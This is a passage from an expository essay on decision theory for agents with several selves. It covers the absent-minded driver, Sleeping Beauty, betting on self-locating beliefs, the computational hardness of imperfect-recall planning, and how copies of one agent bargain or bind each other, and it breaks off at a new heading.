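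Gold's account therefore needs a reason to identify with the person, and she concedes that pursuing one's ends effectively cannot be that reason. A self and a person have different ends, so one must settle which of them is acting before asking what would serve its ends. Appealing to the greater total benefit doesn't help either, because it would equally favour identifying with humanity. Gold thinks the reason may instead be that we need to see ourselves as lasting agents to carry out long projects. She notes that this need might sometimes favour identifying with a group instead of the person.

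### Baqaee's geometric average

If a person does take the point of view of a whole life, they still need some way to balance its parts. Economists usually add up each period's utility, multiplied by a weight. Baqaee (2010), in *Intertemporal Choice*, uses methods from bargaining theory to show that four axioms lead instead to a weighted geometric average. With two periods and weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that sum to 1, the two formulas are

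*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ and *u*₁^*w*₁ × *u*₂^*w*₂.

The geometric average is a weighted version of the product that the Nash bargaining solution maximises. Suppose one plan gives utilities of 9 and 1 in the two periods, and another gives 4 in each. With equal weights, the first plan has the higher ordinary average, 5 against 4, but the second has the higher geometric average, 4 against 3, because a very low utility in one period pulls the geometric average down more.

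Like the Nash solution, the geometric average favours the same plan however each self's utilities are scaled. The ordinary average does not, since multiplying all of the second period's utilities by ten would make it favour the second plan. The geometric average does depend on the zero point, and if we add 10 to the second period's utilities, it favours the first plan by 9.9 to 7.5. In bargaining between people, the zero point is the default, which is what each person gets without a deal. It is less clear what a period of one's own life would get without a deal. *Fairness for Multi-Self Agents* (2018), which treats an agent as a family of selves, sets the zero point at what each self would get from a fair share.

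When no risk is involved, the formulas differ less than they seem to, because taking logarithms turns the geometric average into a weighted sum of log utilities that ranks plans the same way. Risk creates a problem for the geometric average. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out that no group preference satisfying the standard axioms of expected utility will always select the Nash bargaining solution.

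Suppose a coin toss decides whether the two periods get 9 and 1 or 1 and 9. Each period's expected utility is 5. If we take the geometric average of these expectations, the toss is worth 5, although each result is worth only 3. The person would then prefer a coin toss between two equally good plans to either plan, which violates the axioms. If we instead take the geometric average of each result first and then the expectation, the toss is worth 3. It then ranks below a guaranteed 4 in each period, even though both selves would prefer the toss.

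Geometric averages also appear when the parts of a person differ in patience. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) proves that only a weighted geometric mean of discount factors satisfies three conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, compares two dates using only the discount factors for those dates, and never leads to a revised decision. Suppose one part of a person has a discount factor of 0.9 a year and another has 0.5. Their ordinary average is 0.7 after one year and 0.53 after two, so the second year reduces the weight by a smaller proportion than the first, and Strotz's problem of broken plans returns. Their geometric mean is multiplied by the same factor, about 0.67, every year.

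### Pettigrew on past and future selves

A person's values can change, as well as their patience. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Fernando, who can make a binding promise to give a tenth of his pension to charity once he retires. He currently wants to do this, but expects that by retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew proposes choosing by a weighted average of the utilities of one's past, present and future selves.

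Suppose the charity is worth 10 to Fernando now and 3 to him in retirement, while giving to his children is worth 4 now and 8 in retirement. With equal weights, the charity averages 6.5 and the children 6. This counts as a reason to choose the charity even if neither self gains from the other, and the retired Fernando loses by his own standard.

The conflict comes back if each self gives itself extra weight. If the choosing self has a weight of 0.6, the charity wins now by 7.2 to 5.6, but the children would win at retirement by 6.4 to 5.8. So Fernando would have reason to make the promise binding. He wouldn't need to if every self used the same weights, because they would all agree.

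Taking an average also requires a common scale, and one method that Pettigrew discusses sets each self's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of this rule from axioms, one using only the options now available and the other using all the options possible in the setting. The two versions differ over Irene's diet, where the case for keeping the earlier plan again depends on an option that is gone. If all three of her options count, sticking to the diet scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and abandoning it scores 0 + 1 = 1. Once she has kept her jaw free, only two options remain. If only those two count, each is best for one self and worst for the other, so both score 1.

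Past values raise a further difficulty. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but she no longer cares about music and wants to study physics. On the same day, she is offered a place in a band and a place to study physics at university. If her past selves' values carry weight in her decision, a long enough attachment to music could outweigh what she wants now, which few people would accept. But if they carry no weight, her past wishes give her no reason to keep any old plan.

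### Hedden's time-slice rationality

Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, argues that rationality puts no direct constraint on how a person's attitudes at one time should fit with those at another. He defends two principles:

- *Synchronicity*: what attitudes you ought to have at a time does not depend directly on what attitudes you have at other times.
- *Impartiality*: your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

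One of Hedden's arguments uses an imaginary machine that scans a woman in New York, vaporises her body and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. Hedden argues that we can work out what each duplicate ought to believe from her present evidence without settling that question, so the requirements of rationality should not refer to personal identity. He adds that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state.

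Hedden applies the principles here only to beliefs, and treats action elsewhere. If they hold for intentions too, an earlier plan can matter only through something in the person's present state, such as a memory of useful information or a present wish to keep her word. This would rule out the philosopher John Broome's view that rationality requires an intention to persist until some event cancels it. It would be compatible with Gold's account, on which a self resists because at that moment it identifies with the person. Bargains between selves would remain possible, but under Impartiality a deal with an earlier self would have no more force than a similar deal with a neighbour.

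One objection is that some changes of mind seem irrational in themselves. Hedden imagines Frank, a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. Hedden replies that people with the same evidence ought to have the same beliefs, so Frank's beliefs must be irrational at some of those times, each considered on its own.

This reply is harder to extend to preferences. Thoma considers a person whose underlying desires permit her to rank either one episode or two episodes first. Neither ranking is a mistake while she holds it, but if she switches between them and chooses in the sophisticated way, she watches nothing, which she always ranks below one episode. Thoma thinks an argument like Gauthier's could succeed here by giving the person a reason to stick to one ranking, but doubts that many real temptations are like this. A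 defender of Hedden would have to accept that the worker can end up with an outcome that all her selves regret, even though none of them chose irrationally.

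## Selves that cannot remember each other's choices

The worker on the coffee break remembers her resolution when the first episode ends, but no longer wants to keep it. Other agents want the same thing throughout but forget what they have seen or done. Game theorists call this *imperfect recall*. Its most extreme form is *absentmindedness*, in which an agent can't tell whether it has already faced the choice in front of it.

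Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, illustrate it with a man who sits in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. He needs the second exit from the highway. The first leads into a disastrous area, and if he passes both he will have to spend the night at a motel. The two junctions look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. Any rule he adopts will therefore apply at both. Let *p* be the probability that he drives on at a junction:

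| Where he ends up | Payoff | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area (first exit) | 0 | 1 − *p* |
| Home (second exit) | 4 | *p*(1 − *p*) |
| Motel (neither exit) | 1 | *p*² |

His expected payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², or 4*p* − 3*p*². He gets 0 if he always exits and 1 if he always drives on. Tossing a fair coin at each junction gives him an expected payoff of 1.25. The best rule is to drive on with probability 2/3, which gives him 4/3.

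### Why chance helps the driver

A single coin toss in the bar wouldn't help the driver, because it would only choose between always exiting and always driving on. He needs a fresh toss at each junction, so that he has some chance of doing different things at two places he can't tell apart. The identical taxis tossed coins for the same reason.

Someone with perfect recall never gains by leaving a choice to chance. Suppose she randomizes between two options at one point and keeps the rest of her plan fixed. Her expected payoff is then an average of the two options' expected payoffs, so it can't be higher than the larger one. She can choose the better option instead, do the same at every other point, and end up with a plan that involves no chance and is at least as good.

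This argument holds as long as she meets each choice at most once on any path through the problem. It therefore covers many forgetful agents, including someone who has forgotten a fact but knows which decision she is making. It fails for the driver because he may use *p* twice on one trip, which produces the *p*². Piccione and Rubinstein, who credit the result to a 1957 paper by Isbell, show that every absentminded problem has some payoffs for which randomizing does strictly better.

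### The plan and the junction

Suppose the driver can't randomise. In the bar, he decides to drive on at every junction and settle for the motel. When he reaches a junction, he is equally likely to be at either one, given his plan, so exiting seems to be worth half of 4, which is 2. He now prefers to exit, although his wishes haven't changed and he has learned nothing, since he always knew he would reach a junction. But if he then realises that he would have exited at the first junction too, he must conclude that this is the first, and that he should drive on after all.

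Randomising does not remove the conflict. If he planned to drive on with probability 2/3, then over many such nights he would reach two second junctions for every three first ones. He should therefore give probability 3/5 to being at the first. Now suppose he considers driving on with a new probability, *q*, for the rest of the trip. His expected payoff is

(3/5)(4*q* − 3*q*²) + (2/5)(4 − 3*q*).

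His expected payoff is 1.6 if he keeps to the plan of continuing with probability 2/3 and 1.8 if he switches to 1/3, so he wants to switch. The only rule he would not want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9. The expected payoff of that rule, judged from the bar, is about 1.19, less than he would get by tossing a fair coin.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. On their view, the driver at a junction can decide only what to do there. If he comes to the other junction he will decide again, and he knows that the same reasoning will apply. He should therefore hold the other choice fixed at the planned 2/3 and compare his options at this one:

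| | If at the first junction (3/5) | If at the second junction (2/5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exit** | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| **Drive on** | (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The two options are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved that the best plan always passes this test. The test assumes that the driver treats a change of mind at one junction as a single event, not as evidence of what he does in identical circumstances. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their reply to critics, they accept this assumption as plausible but see nothing that compels it. CDT and EDT disagree in the same way about the copy in the prisoner's dilemma.

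Piccione and Rubinstein also think the puzzle is strongest when the driver can't randomise, and there the reply does fail. If he expects to drive on at the other junction, exiting at this one is worth 2 and driving on is worth 1. If he expects to exit at the other junction, he must now be at the first, and driving on would get him home. So whichever rule he expects to follow, he does better by breaking it. An EDT driver doesn't have this problem. If he exits, he always exits and gets 0, and if he drives on, he always drives on and gets 1, so he drives on.

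### Sleeping Beauty

The driver's estimate of 3/5 is controversial. Philosophers usually debate such estimates using the Sleeping Beauty case, which Adam Elga published in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but on waking she can't tell what day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

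*Halfers* answer one half, because Beauty thought so on Sunday and has learned nothing since, as she was always going to wake at least once. *Thirders* answer one third, because over many runs of the experiment, a third of the awakenings would follow heads. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann and colleagues side with the thirders' way of counting and hold that absentmindedness can change probabilities even without new information.

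*Thirding* and *halfing* are general methods of assigning probabilities. Thirding weights each possible course of events by how often it would put the agent in the present situation. Halfing keeps the original probability of each course of events that includes the situation at least once, then divides that probability among the moments at which the agent might be.

The driver's 3/5 comes from thirding. A halfer would start with a 1/3 chance that the trip ends at the first exit and a 2/3 chance that it reaches the second junction. He would then split the 2/3 evenly between the junctions, so his probability of being at the first would be 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. If the driver used that figure in the comparison above, exiting would be worth 4/3 and driving on 5/3, so he would abandon the best plan even while holding his choice at the other junction fixed.

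### Matching beliefs to a decision theory

Whether a belief leads to good decisions depends on the decision theory paired with it. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) uses a game in which Beauty presses Left or Right each time she wakes. Left pays 3 if the coin landed heads, Right pays 2 on each of the two days if it landed tails, and the other presses pay nothing. In a variant, Left pays 5 on heads.

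These are the payoffs that Beauty would expect from each button, first as judged on Sunday for pressing it every time, and then as four kinds of agent would calculate them on waking:

| | Left, paying 3 | Right | Left, paying 5 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunday's view** | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| **CDT with thirding** | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| **EDT with halfing** | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
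| **CDT with halfing** | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| **EDT with thirding** | 1.00 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 2.67 |

Right is the better policy in the original game, and Left is better in the variant. Two of the four agents choose the better button in both games. An EDT halfer gives tails a probability of one half and counts both payments she would receive on tails, because pressing a button today is evidence that she presses it on the other day too. Her expected payoffs therefore equal those calculated on Sunday. A CDT thirder counts only the present payment but gives tails a probability of two thirds. Because Beauty wakes 1.5 times on average, the thirder's expected payoffs are all two thirds of those calculated on Sunday, so she ranks the buttons in the same order.

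An EDT thirder counts the tails awakenings twice, once when she raises the probability of tails and again when she doubles its payoff. In the variant this makes Right look better, by 8/3 to 5/3, so she gives up a policy worth 2.5 for one worth 2. An absentminded driver who reasoned this way would drive on with a probability of about 0.53, which is worth about 1.28 judged from the bar, instead of 1.33. A CDT halfer makes the opposite mistake of not counting the second awakening at all, so she presses Left in the original game and gets 1.5 when she could have had 2.

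Conitzer proves that a CDT thirder always does as well as possible in *additive* games, where each choice contributes a separate amount to the total and has no effect on later awakenings. The selves in such a game have nothing to coordinate, because the best choice at one awakening doesn't depend on what happens at the others.

### Betting against Beauty

The CDT halfer's mistake can guarantee that she loses money. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one, although together they guarantee a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes one by Christopher Hitchcock. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her another that costs 10 and pays 20 on heads. A CDT halfer considers all of these bets fair. If the coin lands heads, she loses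 15 on the first bet and gains 10 on the second, for a net loss of 5. If it lands tails, she gains 15 on the first bet and then loses 10 twice, which is also a net loss of 5.

An EDT halfer avoids the trap by turning down the second kind of bet, because she sees that accepting it would cost her 20 on tails and gain her only 10 on heads. The philosopher Rachael Briggs proved that EDT halfers and CDT thirders are both safe from such bets, provided Beauty has the same information every time she wakes.

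These bets can't settle what Beauty should believe, since halfers can blame CDT for the loss. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the answer of one half and blames the loss on CDT, which it argues is the wrong theory for this problem. Conitzer sees some merit in thirding but expects committed halfers to remain unconvinced.

Briggs's proviso matters to EDT. In another of Conitzer's examples, a three-sided coin decides whether Beauty wakes once in one situation (say, a red room), once in another (a blue room), or once in each. If she wakes only once, pressing Left pays 3. If she wakes in both rooms, pressing Right pays 2 each time. On average, always pressing Left is worth (2/3) × 3 = 2, and always pressing Right is worth (1/3) × 4, or about 1.33.

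When she wakes in the red room, she rules out waking only in the blue room and gives the other two possibilities half each. The rooms are symmetrical, so her choice here is strong evidence of her choice in the other. Left is worth 1.5 and Right is worth 2 (half of 4), so she presses Right. She would have done the same in the blue room. Her mistake is to ignore the blue-only case, where pressing Right would lose her 3. UDT avoids this error because it compares policies using her Sunday probabilities, which still include that case.

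### Plans that no self wants to change

Outside additive games, the selves do need to coordinate. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies when a plan is stable, meaning that the agent would not want to depart from it at any point of choice she reaches. It compares two ways of judging a departure. A CDT thirder assumes that she departs only this once, while an EDT halfer assumes that she departs every time she is in this situation but keeps to the plan in all others, even similar ones. This restriction removes the problem with the two rooms.

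The ex ante best plan is stable by both standards, and every plan that is stable for the EDT halfer is also stable for the CDT thirder. For the driver, this is because the EDT halfer at the junction values a rule at 4*p* − 3*p*², just as in the bar, while the CDT thirder in effect looks at the slope of that curve, which is zero at the top.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the CDT half of this result from forgetful selves to predictors. In Newcomb's problem, the agent might suppose that the predictor works by simulating her, and that she has an even chance of being the simulation. If she is, leaving the thousand dollars causes the predictor to put a million in the box. If she isn't, it costs her a thousand. On average she gains $499,500, so even under CDT she should leave the thousand. The approach works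 for many less exact predictors, but it can fail if a small change in the agent's probabilities can make the prediction jump.

### Stable plans that are worse than the best

The best plan is stable, but the selves may not find it. In Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues' *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), an agent chooses left or right twice and has forgotten the first choice when she makes the second. The payoffs are those of Gold's Hi-Lo game, with 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times and nothing for a mismatch. As in that game, the worse plan, "always left", is also stable, and it would still be stable if the 2 were a million. EDT doesn't help here, because the agent knows which of the two choices she is making and the standard treats them as separate situations.

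With a working memory, the trap would disappear. The earlier self could go right, and the later self would see this and follow.

When an agent's selves face identical situations, EDT can give it a reason to abandon a bad plan when CDT does not. Tewolde and colleagues describe a driver who passes three identical junctions. His home, at the last exit, is worth 6, and everywhere else is worth 0. If he plans always to exit, CDT gives him no reason to change, because driving on once would only take him to the second exit, which is also worth 0. An EDT driver who considers tossing a coin assumes he would toss one at every junction, which has an expected value of 6 × 1/8 = 0.75. His best plan is to drive on with probability 2/3 at each junction, for an expected value of about 0.89.

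The original driver can fall into a similar trap. Piccione and Rubinstein report Grove and Halpern's observation that he values the trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 at a junction, because the longer trips, which never end in disaster, contain two junctions and so count double. Suppose somebody at each junction offers him 1.5 to stop there. A policy of accepting is worth 1.5, which is more than the 4/3 he expects from refusing. But a CDT thirder who planned to refuse compares 1.5 with 1.6 and keeps refusing. An EDT halfer still values the plan to refuse at 4/3, so he accepts the offer.

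Conitzer's game Three Awakenings removes any dispute about beliefs. Beauty wakes on exactly three days, with no coin toss, and presses Left or Right each time. These are the payoffs:

| Times she presses Right | Payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | $200 |
| 1 | $300 |
| 2 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 |

Suppose she is sure that she makes the same choice on both of the other days. If she presses Left on both, pressing Right today raises her payoff from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on both, pressing Right today raises it from $0 to $100. A CDT agent therefore presses Right every day and gets $100. She would have got $200 by always pressing Left, and an expected payoff of about $221 by pressing Right with a probability of about 15 per cent each day.

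Everyone agrees that Beauty should give each day a probability of one third, so her bad result can't come from a mistaken belief about where she is. Conitzer concludes that we should be wary of judging such beliefs by how much money people make by acting on them.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

An agent could avoid these traps by working out the best plan in advance, as it would under UDT or Gold's team reasoning. Finding that plan takes a line of algebra for a driver with two junctions, but it can be very hard in general.

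The expected payoff of a plan is always a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, as 4*p* − 3*p*² is for the driver, and Tewolde and colleagues show how to turn any polynomial into a decision problem with imperfect recall. Finding the best plan therefore means maximizing a polynomial that may have many local peaks. This task is *NP-hard*, which means that if some method could solve it in time that grew only as a power of the problem's size, every problem in the large class NP could be solved that way too. Nobody knows of such a method. The 2024 paper shows that it is hard even to tell whether some plan reaches a target or every plan misses it by a fixed share of the payoff range, for any share below one eighth. Fast methods do exist for agents with perfect recall.

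A stable plan is easier to find than the best plan. For a CDT thirder, a plan is stable if no small change to its probabilities would bring an immediate gain, so a computer can search for one by repeatedly making small improvements. Finding a rough approximation takes only polynomial time. Finding a stable plan to high precision still appears to be hard, though probably less hard than finding the best plan. For an EDT halfer, the 2024 paper finds that a rough approximation is still quick to compute if the number of options at each choice is limited.

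*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several planning methods on 61 problems. Some involved an agent that can't tell simulated tests from real use. Others resembled the game Battleship, played by someone who forgets every missed shot. Gurobi, a commercial program, guarantees the best plan if it finishes, but it finished on only 28 per cent of the problems.

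The other methods searched for plans that are stable under CDT. Ordinary gradient descent, which keeps moving in the steepest uphill direction, matched the highest value found by any method on 44 per cent of the problems. A version of *regret matching*, which weights options in proportion to how much better they would have done so far, did so on 70 per cent and was usually much faster.

In the paper's individually listed results, these methods found the best plan in every problem where Gurobi had confirmed which plan was best, but Gurobi could do so only for the smaller problems. In one of the larger random problems, Gurobi found a plan worth 0.69 before it ran out of time, while regret matching typically reached a plan worth only 0.65. The researchers also built a problem in which all their uphill methods end at a stable plan that is arbitrarily worse than the best one.

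### What the selves could trade

Moving from a stable plan to the best one is never a trade in these cases, however much better the best one is. Piccione and Rubinstein model the self in each situation as a separate player and give every player the same payoff. The driver's selves at the two junctions also have the same evidence, and therefore the same beliefs, so any improvement is a gain from coordination.

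The driver in the bar cannot gain by selling the trip to his later self, even though he values it at 4/3 and his later self values it at 1.6. Both care only about the final payoff of the whole trip, so a payment from one to the other would leave neither better nor worse off.

Splitting the driver into independent agents would not give him more to share either. The economist Itzhak Gilboa models him as two agents, either of whom may come to a junction first. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this game has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always drives on, for an average payoff of 2. The driver can't achieve this because he can't tell which agent he is, and no bargain between his selves would change that.

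Forgetful selves would have something to trade if each cared about its own share. Conitzer imagines a Sleeping Beauty who cares only about the chocolate she gets today. Suppose she wakes on both days and can give up one piece each day so that her other self gets three. Each self would gain two pieces if both gave one up, but they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither would remember what the other had done.

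## Copies of one agent and the question of which copy you are

Sleeping Beauty's selves wake on different days, whereas copies of a person made by a machine would exist at the same time. Each copy might still be unable to tell which one it is. If the copies all want the same outcome, they have nothing to bargain over. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "updateless dilemma" makes it less obvious that they would go on wanting whatever the original wanted.

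In this problem, you know there will soon be 20 copies of you, and you care equally about all of them. A coin toss decides which rooms they wake in. (Yudkowsky used an unknown binary digit of pi, but the arithmetic is the same.) The experimenter then asks everyone in a green room whether to pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. The deal goes ahead only if they all agree.

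| | Copies in green rooms | Copies in red rooms | Total if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 18 | 2 | 18 − 6 = $12 |
| **Tails** | 2 | 18 | 2 − 54 = −$52 |

Before you are copied, agreeing has an expected value of ½ × 12 − ½ × 52 = −$20, so you want your copies to refuse. Heads puts nine times as many copies in green rooms as tails does, so if you are a thirder and wake in a green room, you are now 90 per cent sure of heads. If you also assume that everyone in a green room will answer as you do, agreeing has an expected value of 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = $5.60. You now want to agree, although you care about the same things as before.

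Yudkowsky first suspected that the problem came from adding up gains over a varying number of green-room copies. But the reversal also occurs if the copies care only about how many paperclips exist. Suppose that agreeing creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. The expected value of agreeing is −1 paperclip beforehand and 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6 after a copy sees green.

### The same reversal without copies

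Copying isn't essential either. *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem*, named after the commenter who came up with the idea, describes ten ordinary people who all want to raise money for a charity. On heads, the organiser picks one of them at random as a "decider". On tails, he picks nine. He tells each person privately whether they are a decider, and the deciders then say yea or nay without consulting each other. These are the donations:

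| | All deciders say yea | All deciders say nay |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads (one decider)** | $100 | $700 |
| **Tails (nine deciders)** | $1,000 | $700 |

If the deciders disagree, the charity gets nothing. A group planning in advance should choose nay, which is worth $700, over yea, which is worth $550 on average. But someone who learns they are a decider should be 90 per cent sure of tails. If they assume all the deciders will answer alike, yea now seems worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910.

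The 90 per cent figure is hard to fault in this version. In the version with rooms, a halfer can say that seeing green is no evidence about the coin, because some copy was bound to see green either way. Here the ten people existed all along and each might not have been picked, so being picked is ordinary evidence. Deciders who used the 90 per cent figure to place private bets on the coin would do well.

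Some commenters on the problem place the mistake elsewhere, pointing out that the $910 leaves out the times when you are not a decider. In that half of cases, the coin is 90 per cent likely to have landed heads, and a policy of saying yea brings in an average of only 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 100 = $190. The average of $910 and $190 is the original $550. Compared with nay, yea therefore gains $210 on average when you are a decider and loses $510 when you aren't.

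Others say that a decider should take credit for only a share of the result. On tails, nine people make the decision together, so each is responsible for a ninth of the result. Yea is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110, and nay is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140. Nick Bostrom suggested the same remedy for the paperclip case. Each green-room copy would count 1/18 of the gain on heads and half of the loss on tails, so agreeing would be worth 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.1 paperclips.

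One can also object to the assumption that the others will answer as you do. A CDT agent would hold their answers fixed. If the other deciders are going to say nay, saying yea is worth $10 and saying nay is worth $700. If they are going to say yea, saying yea is worth $910 and saying nay is worth $70. Under CDT, the plan where everyone says yea and the plan where everyone says nay are therefore both stable, as in Hi-Lo.

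The $910 figure is wrong because it double counts, as the EDT thirder does in the Sleeping Beauty games. Dividing up responsibility removes the extra weight from the payoff, and halfing, where it applies, removes it from the probability. UDT 1.1 avoids the error by choosing a policy in advance. The idea, according to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, is that you are "all your copies at once" until you learn which one you are.

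Refusing the bet is a coordination gain because the copies all want the same total, but they disagree about the facts. A copy in a red room thinks tails is 90 per cent likely and values the bet at 0.1 × 12 − 0.9 × 52 = −$45.60. The original's value of −$20 is the average of −$45.60 and the green-room copies' $5.60. The red-room copies would pay a lot to stop the bet, but nobody asks them whether to take it.

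### Copies who care about themselves

Now suppose that each copy cares only about its own money. Before the copying, you have an even chance of waking in either colour of room, so the deal is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 3 = −$1 to you. Once you wake in a green room, it is worth $1, whichever way the coin landed. This reversal comes from a change in whose money you care about. Halfers and thirders agree about it because it doesn't depend on how likely heads is.

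Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011) gives a simpler case. Someone is about to copy you and let one of the copies choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, you have an even chance of becoming either copy, so you want the one that chooses to give the other 2 units. That policy is worth 1 unit to you on average, while the selfish policy is worth only half a unit. But the copy that chooses knows which one it is, and it takes the 1 unit because it would otherwise get nothing.

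Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the other copy has no choice to make here. Acting generously is therefore no evidence that the chooser will get anything back, and under both EDT and CDT, the chooser keeps the 1 unit.

Whether the copies have a gain from trade depends on whether the chooser is known yet. Before anyone knows which copy will choose, the generous policy is better for each future copy. Afterwards, it makes the receiver better off at the chooser's expense. If the receiver could hand back 1.5 of its 2 units, both would gain compared with the selfish choice, but it has no way to return them or to promise that it will.

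### Binding copies before they exist

An agent that expects its copies to choose selfishly would want to bind them. It could arrange a penalty for the selfish choice or change what the copies will want. Yudkowsky thinks an agent that cares about its own future, but not about copies of itself, will tend to change itself so that its copies care about one another. Judged from before the copying, this change improves the agent's own prospects.

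Wei Dai uses the case to ask how anything could be selfish, and describes three designs for a selfish agent. The first agent cares only about what it perceives. The second has a detailed description of itself written permanently into its goals. The third starts out caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing. The first and third agents would want to change themselves before being copied. The second would not, but people are not born with descriptions of themselves in their brains.

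A commenter replied that no description is needed, because a goal can point to whoever has it, just as "byte 500 on this disk" picks out different data on different computers. This seems a fair account of everyday selfishness. But copying is a problem for it, because the same pointer then picks out two people, and the original has to decide what it wants for both.

Suppose the copying has already happened and nobody bound the copies. An agent whose values changed with its observations could freeze them as they are now, and the chooser would keep its 1 unit. Or it could decide that the change was a mistake and restore the values it had before the copying, and the chooser would give the other copy 2 units. But it is hard to see why it should stop there, and if it goes back to before its first observation, it stops being selfish at all. Wei Dai thinks an agent that judges itself by its current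 values would freeze them. He thinks people also judge their values by philosophical argument, but he doesn't claim to know where that leads.

### When nobody did the binding

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) argues that a commitment an agent would once have wanted to make, but didn't, should not affect its choice now. EDT recommends the best available act. A commitment makes some acts unavailable, so an agent who can commit in advance should do so. If it didn't commit, all the acts are still available, and it should choose among them by its present beliefs.

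He defends this even when it leads to a certain loss. Suppose Beauty is offered a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she is offered another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. The first bet has an expected value of $1.50. When an EDT thirder wakes, she gives tails a probability of two thirds and expects to win $6 twice if the coin landed tails, so she values the second bet at (2/3) × 12 − (1/3) × 19, or about $1.67. She takes every bet and loses $2 whichever way the coin lands.

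DiGiovanni says Beauty will avoid the loss if she can commit herself on Sunday. If she wakes without having committed, the second bet is a good one by her own beliefs, whether or not she took the first. He appeals to Hedden's point that several people can predictably bring about a result that is bad for all of them without any of them being irrational. If the selves of one person are like separate people in this respect, the sure loss doesn't show that any of them made a mistake.

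Wei Dai objected that agents who expect to be copied will stop their successors from reasoning this way, so in the long run nearly all selves would descend from agents who had done that. Wei Dai thought it would be strange if the correct way to reason were one that hardly anybody used. DiGiovanni answered that those selves would reason differently because their predecessors had bound them, and that his own predecessors had not bound him.

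Wei Dai then suggested that a person could correct the omission by deciding to act as though, say, their fifteen-year-old self had made the commitment, reasoning that the teenager would have made it if they had known about the idea. DiGiovanni sees nothing to correct, because the omission is a mistake only from the point of view of an earlier self who never faced the question. Another commenter asked why a younger self, who knew less, should have the power to set a person's values permanently.

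The copy in Wei Dai's example is a slightly harder case for DiGiovanni than someone with no relevant past, because it remembers wanting the chooser to be generous. But it can remember that wish without still having it, like the worker on the coffee break. If nobody bound the copy, it has reason to give up its 1 unit only if it still cares about the other copy or accepts a theory like UDT and applies it with the values it had before the copying.

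### Linked decisions

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) tries to work out what copies should do without assigning a probability to being any particular copy. His theory uses only ordinary probabilities, such as one half for a fair coin landing heads, what the copies value, and how their decisions are connected.

He uses the term *linking* for a restriction on the decisions that two agents could jointly make. A linking is *self-confirming* if the agents will make it true by believing it. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both copies believe that they will choose alike, each prefers to cooperate, so they do choose alike and the linking is self-confirming. If both believe that they will make opposite choices, each prefers to defect, so they choose alike and this linking is not self-confirming.

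An agent that follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same, then chooses the act with the highest expected utility given that linking. Armstrong describes the theory as UDT applied to problems about copies. He notes that CDT can be seen as using its own linking, in which each agent expects the other to choose as if their decisions were independent.

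Three principles support the theory when the copies are exactly alike:

- An agent can commit its later selves to a decision, unless they won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences.
- How a problem came about makes no difference to what the agents in it should do.
- If two problems have the same possible linked decisions, with the same utilities for each agent, the agents should decide the same way in both.

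The first principle doesn't apply to selfish copies, because their preferences differ and so the original can't count on them to keep a commitment. Armstrong needs the third principle to cover them, and he expects defenders of CDT to reject it because it treats separate decisions as one. He replies that selfish agents could regard the principle as a deal, since each would be better off if all of them followed it. This seems right before the copies know who they are, but it gives Wei Dai's chooser no reason to be generous, because that copy gains nothing from the deal by the time it has to act.

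### Pricing a ticket

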